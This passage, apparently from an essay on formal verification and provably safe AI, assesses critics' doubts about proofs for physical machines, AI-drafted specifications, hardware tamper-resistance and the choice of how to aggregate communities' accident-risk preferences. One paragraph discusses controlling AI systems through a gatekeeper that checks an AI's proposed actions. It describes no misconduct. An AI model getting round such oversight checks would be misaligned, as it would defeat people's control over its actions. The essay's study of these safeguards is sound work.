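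The forecast about theorem proving has held up well. Dickson also underestimated how soon AI would help with definitions and translation, since ordinary language models have now drafted formulas for more than a hundred driving laws, and a vocabulary for them. They did this by reading and writing, which many copies of a model can do quickly. His doubts about modelling are harder to dismiss when the modelling requires new experiments. A thousand AI agents can read every paper on a virus in a day, but if nobody has measured how its proteins behave, they will have to wait for someone to do so in a laboratory.

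Finally, Dickson asks how a buyer could know that a proof describes the machine she has and not a slightly different one. Ammann proposes cryptographic identification and tamper-resistant hardware. Ammann's 2026 plan still lists this as an open problem, so Dickson seems to have been right that it is difficult. Better specifications wouldn't remove the need for physical inspection, and that inspection would add to the price of a guarantee even if AI wrote the specification for free.

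A related worry is that nobody can prove much about a large neural network itself. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. Ammann, in a reply, quotes his view that model weights are intractable to reason about. Ammann and Omohundro mostly agree about the weights and would instead have a gatekeeper check the AI's proposed actions. The gatekeeper then needs an even better specification of permitted actions, which again requires defining "authorized".

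### What mathematics can contribute to modelling and choice

Formalized mathematics helps directly with only a small part of modelling. Libraries such as Mathlib define derivatives and probabilities, and a prover can show that a model contradicts itself or has a surprising consequence. The larger effect is probably indirect, because the general language models that have become much better at formalizing textbooks should also get better at drafting models of machines. Saha and colleagues used general language models rather than specialized provers, and they expect their method to improve as those language models do.

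The most direct evidence of AI specifying a system's surroundings comes from software. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a method in which AI agents read the documentation of the libraries and services that a program relies on, and write a formal description of how they behave. The agents can also generate tests and prove that the description agrees with them, and a user can review the results to find modelling errors. The paper warns that this isn't a complete verification, partly because nobody has formally established that the description of the surroundings is right. The method is still a promising way to reduce the work, because an AI can run a software library thousands of times to see what it does. An AI can't learn how fast a particular reactor leaks heat in the same way, because nobody can overheat a reactor thousands of times, and it can't derive the rate from the theorems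 in Mathlib.

Progress in mathematics doesn't bear directly on the choice of what a specification should require. AI may help people see what they are choosing, and Ammann wants research on formulas for combining the preferences of the groups affected, but people have to choose the formula too. Suppose one town near a reactor would accept a yearly accident risk of 1 in 10,000, and another would accept 1 in 1,000,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 20,000, while the geometric average (the square root of the product) is 1 in 100,000, which is five times stricter. Lean can check either calculation, but the towns would still have to agree on which average to use.
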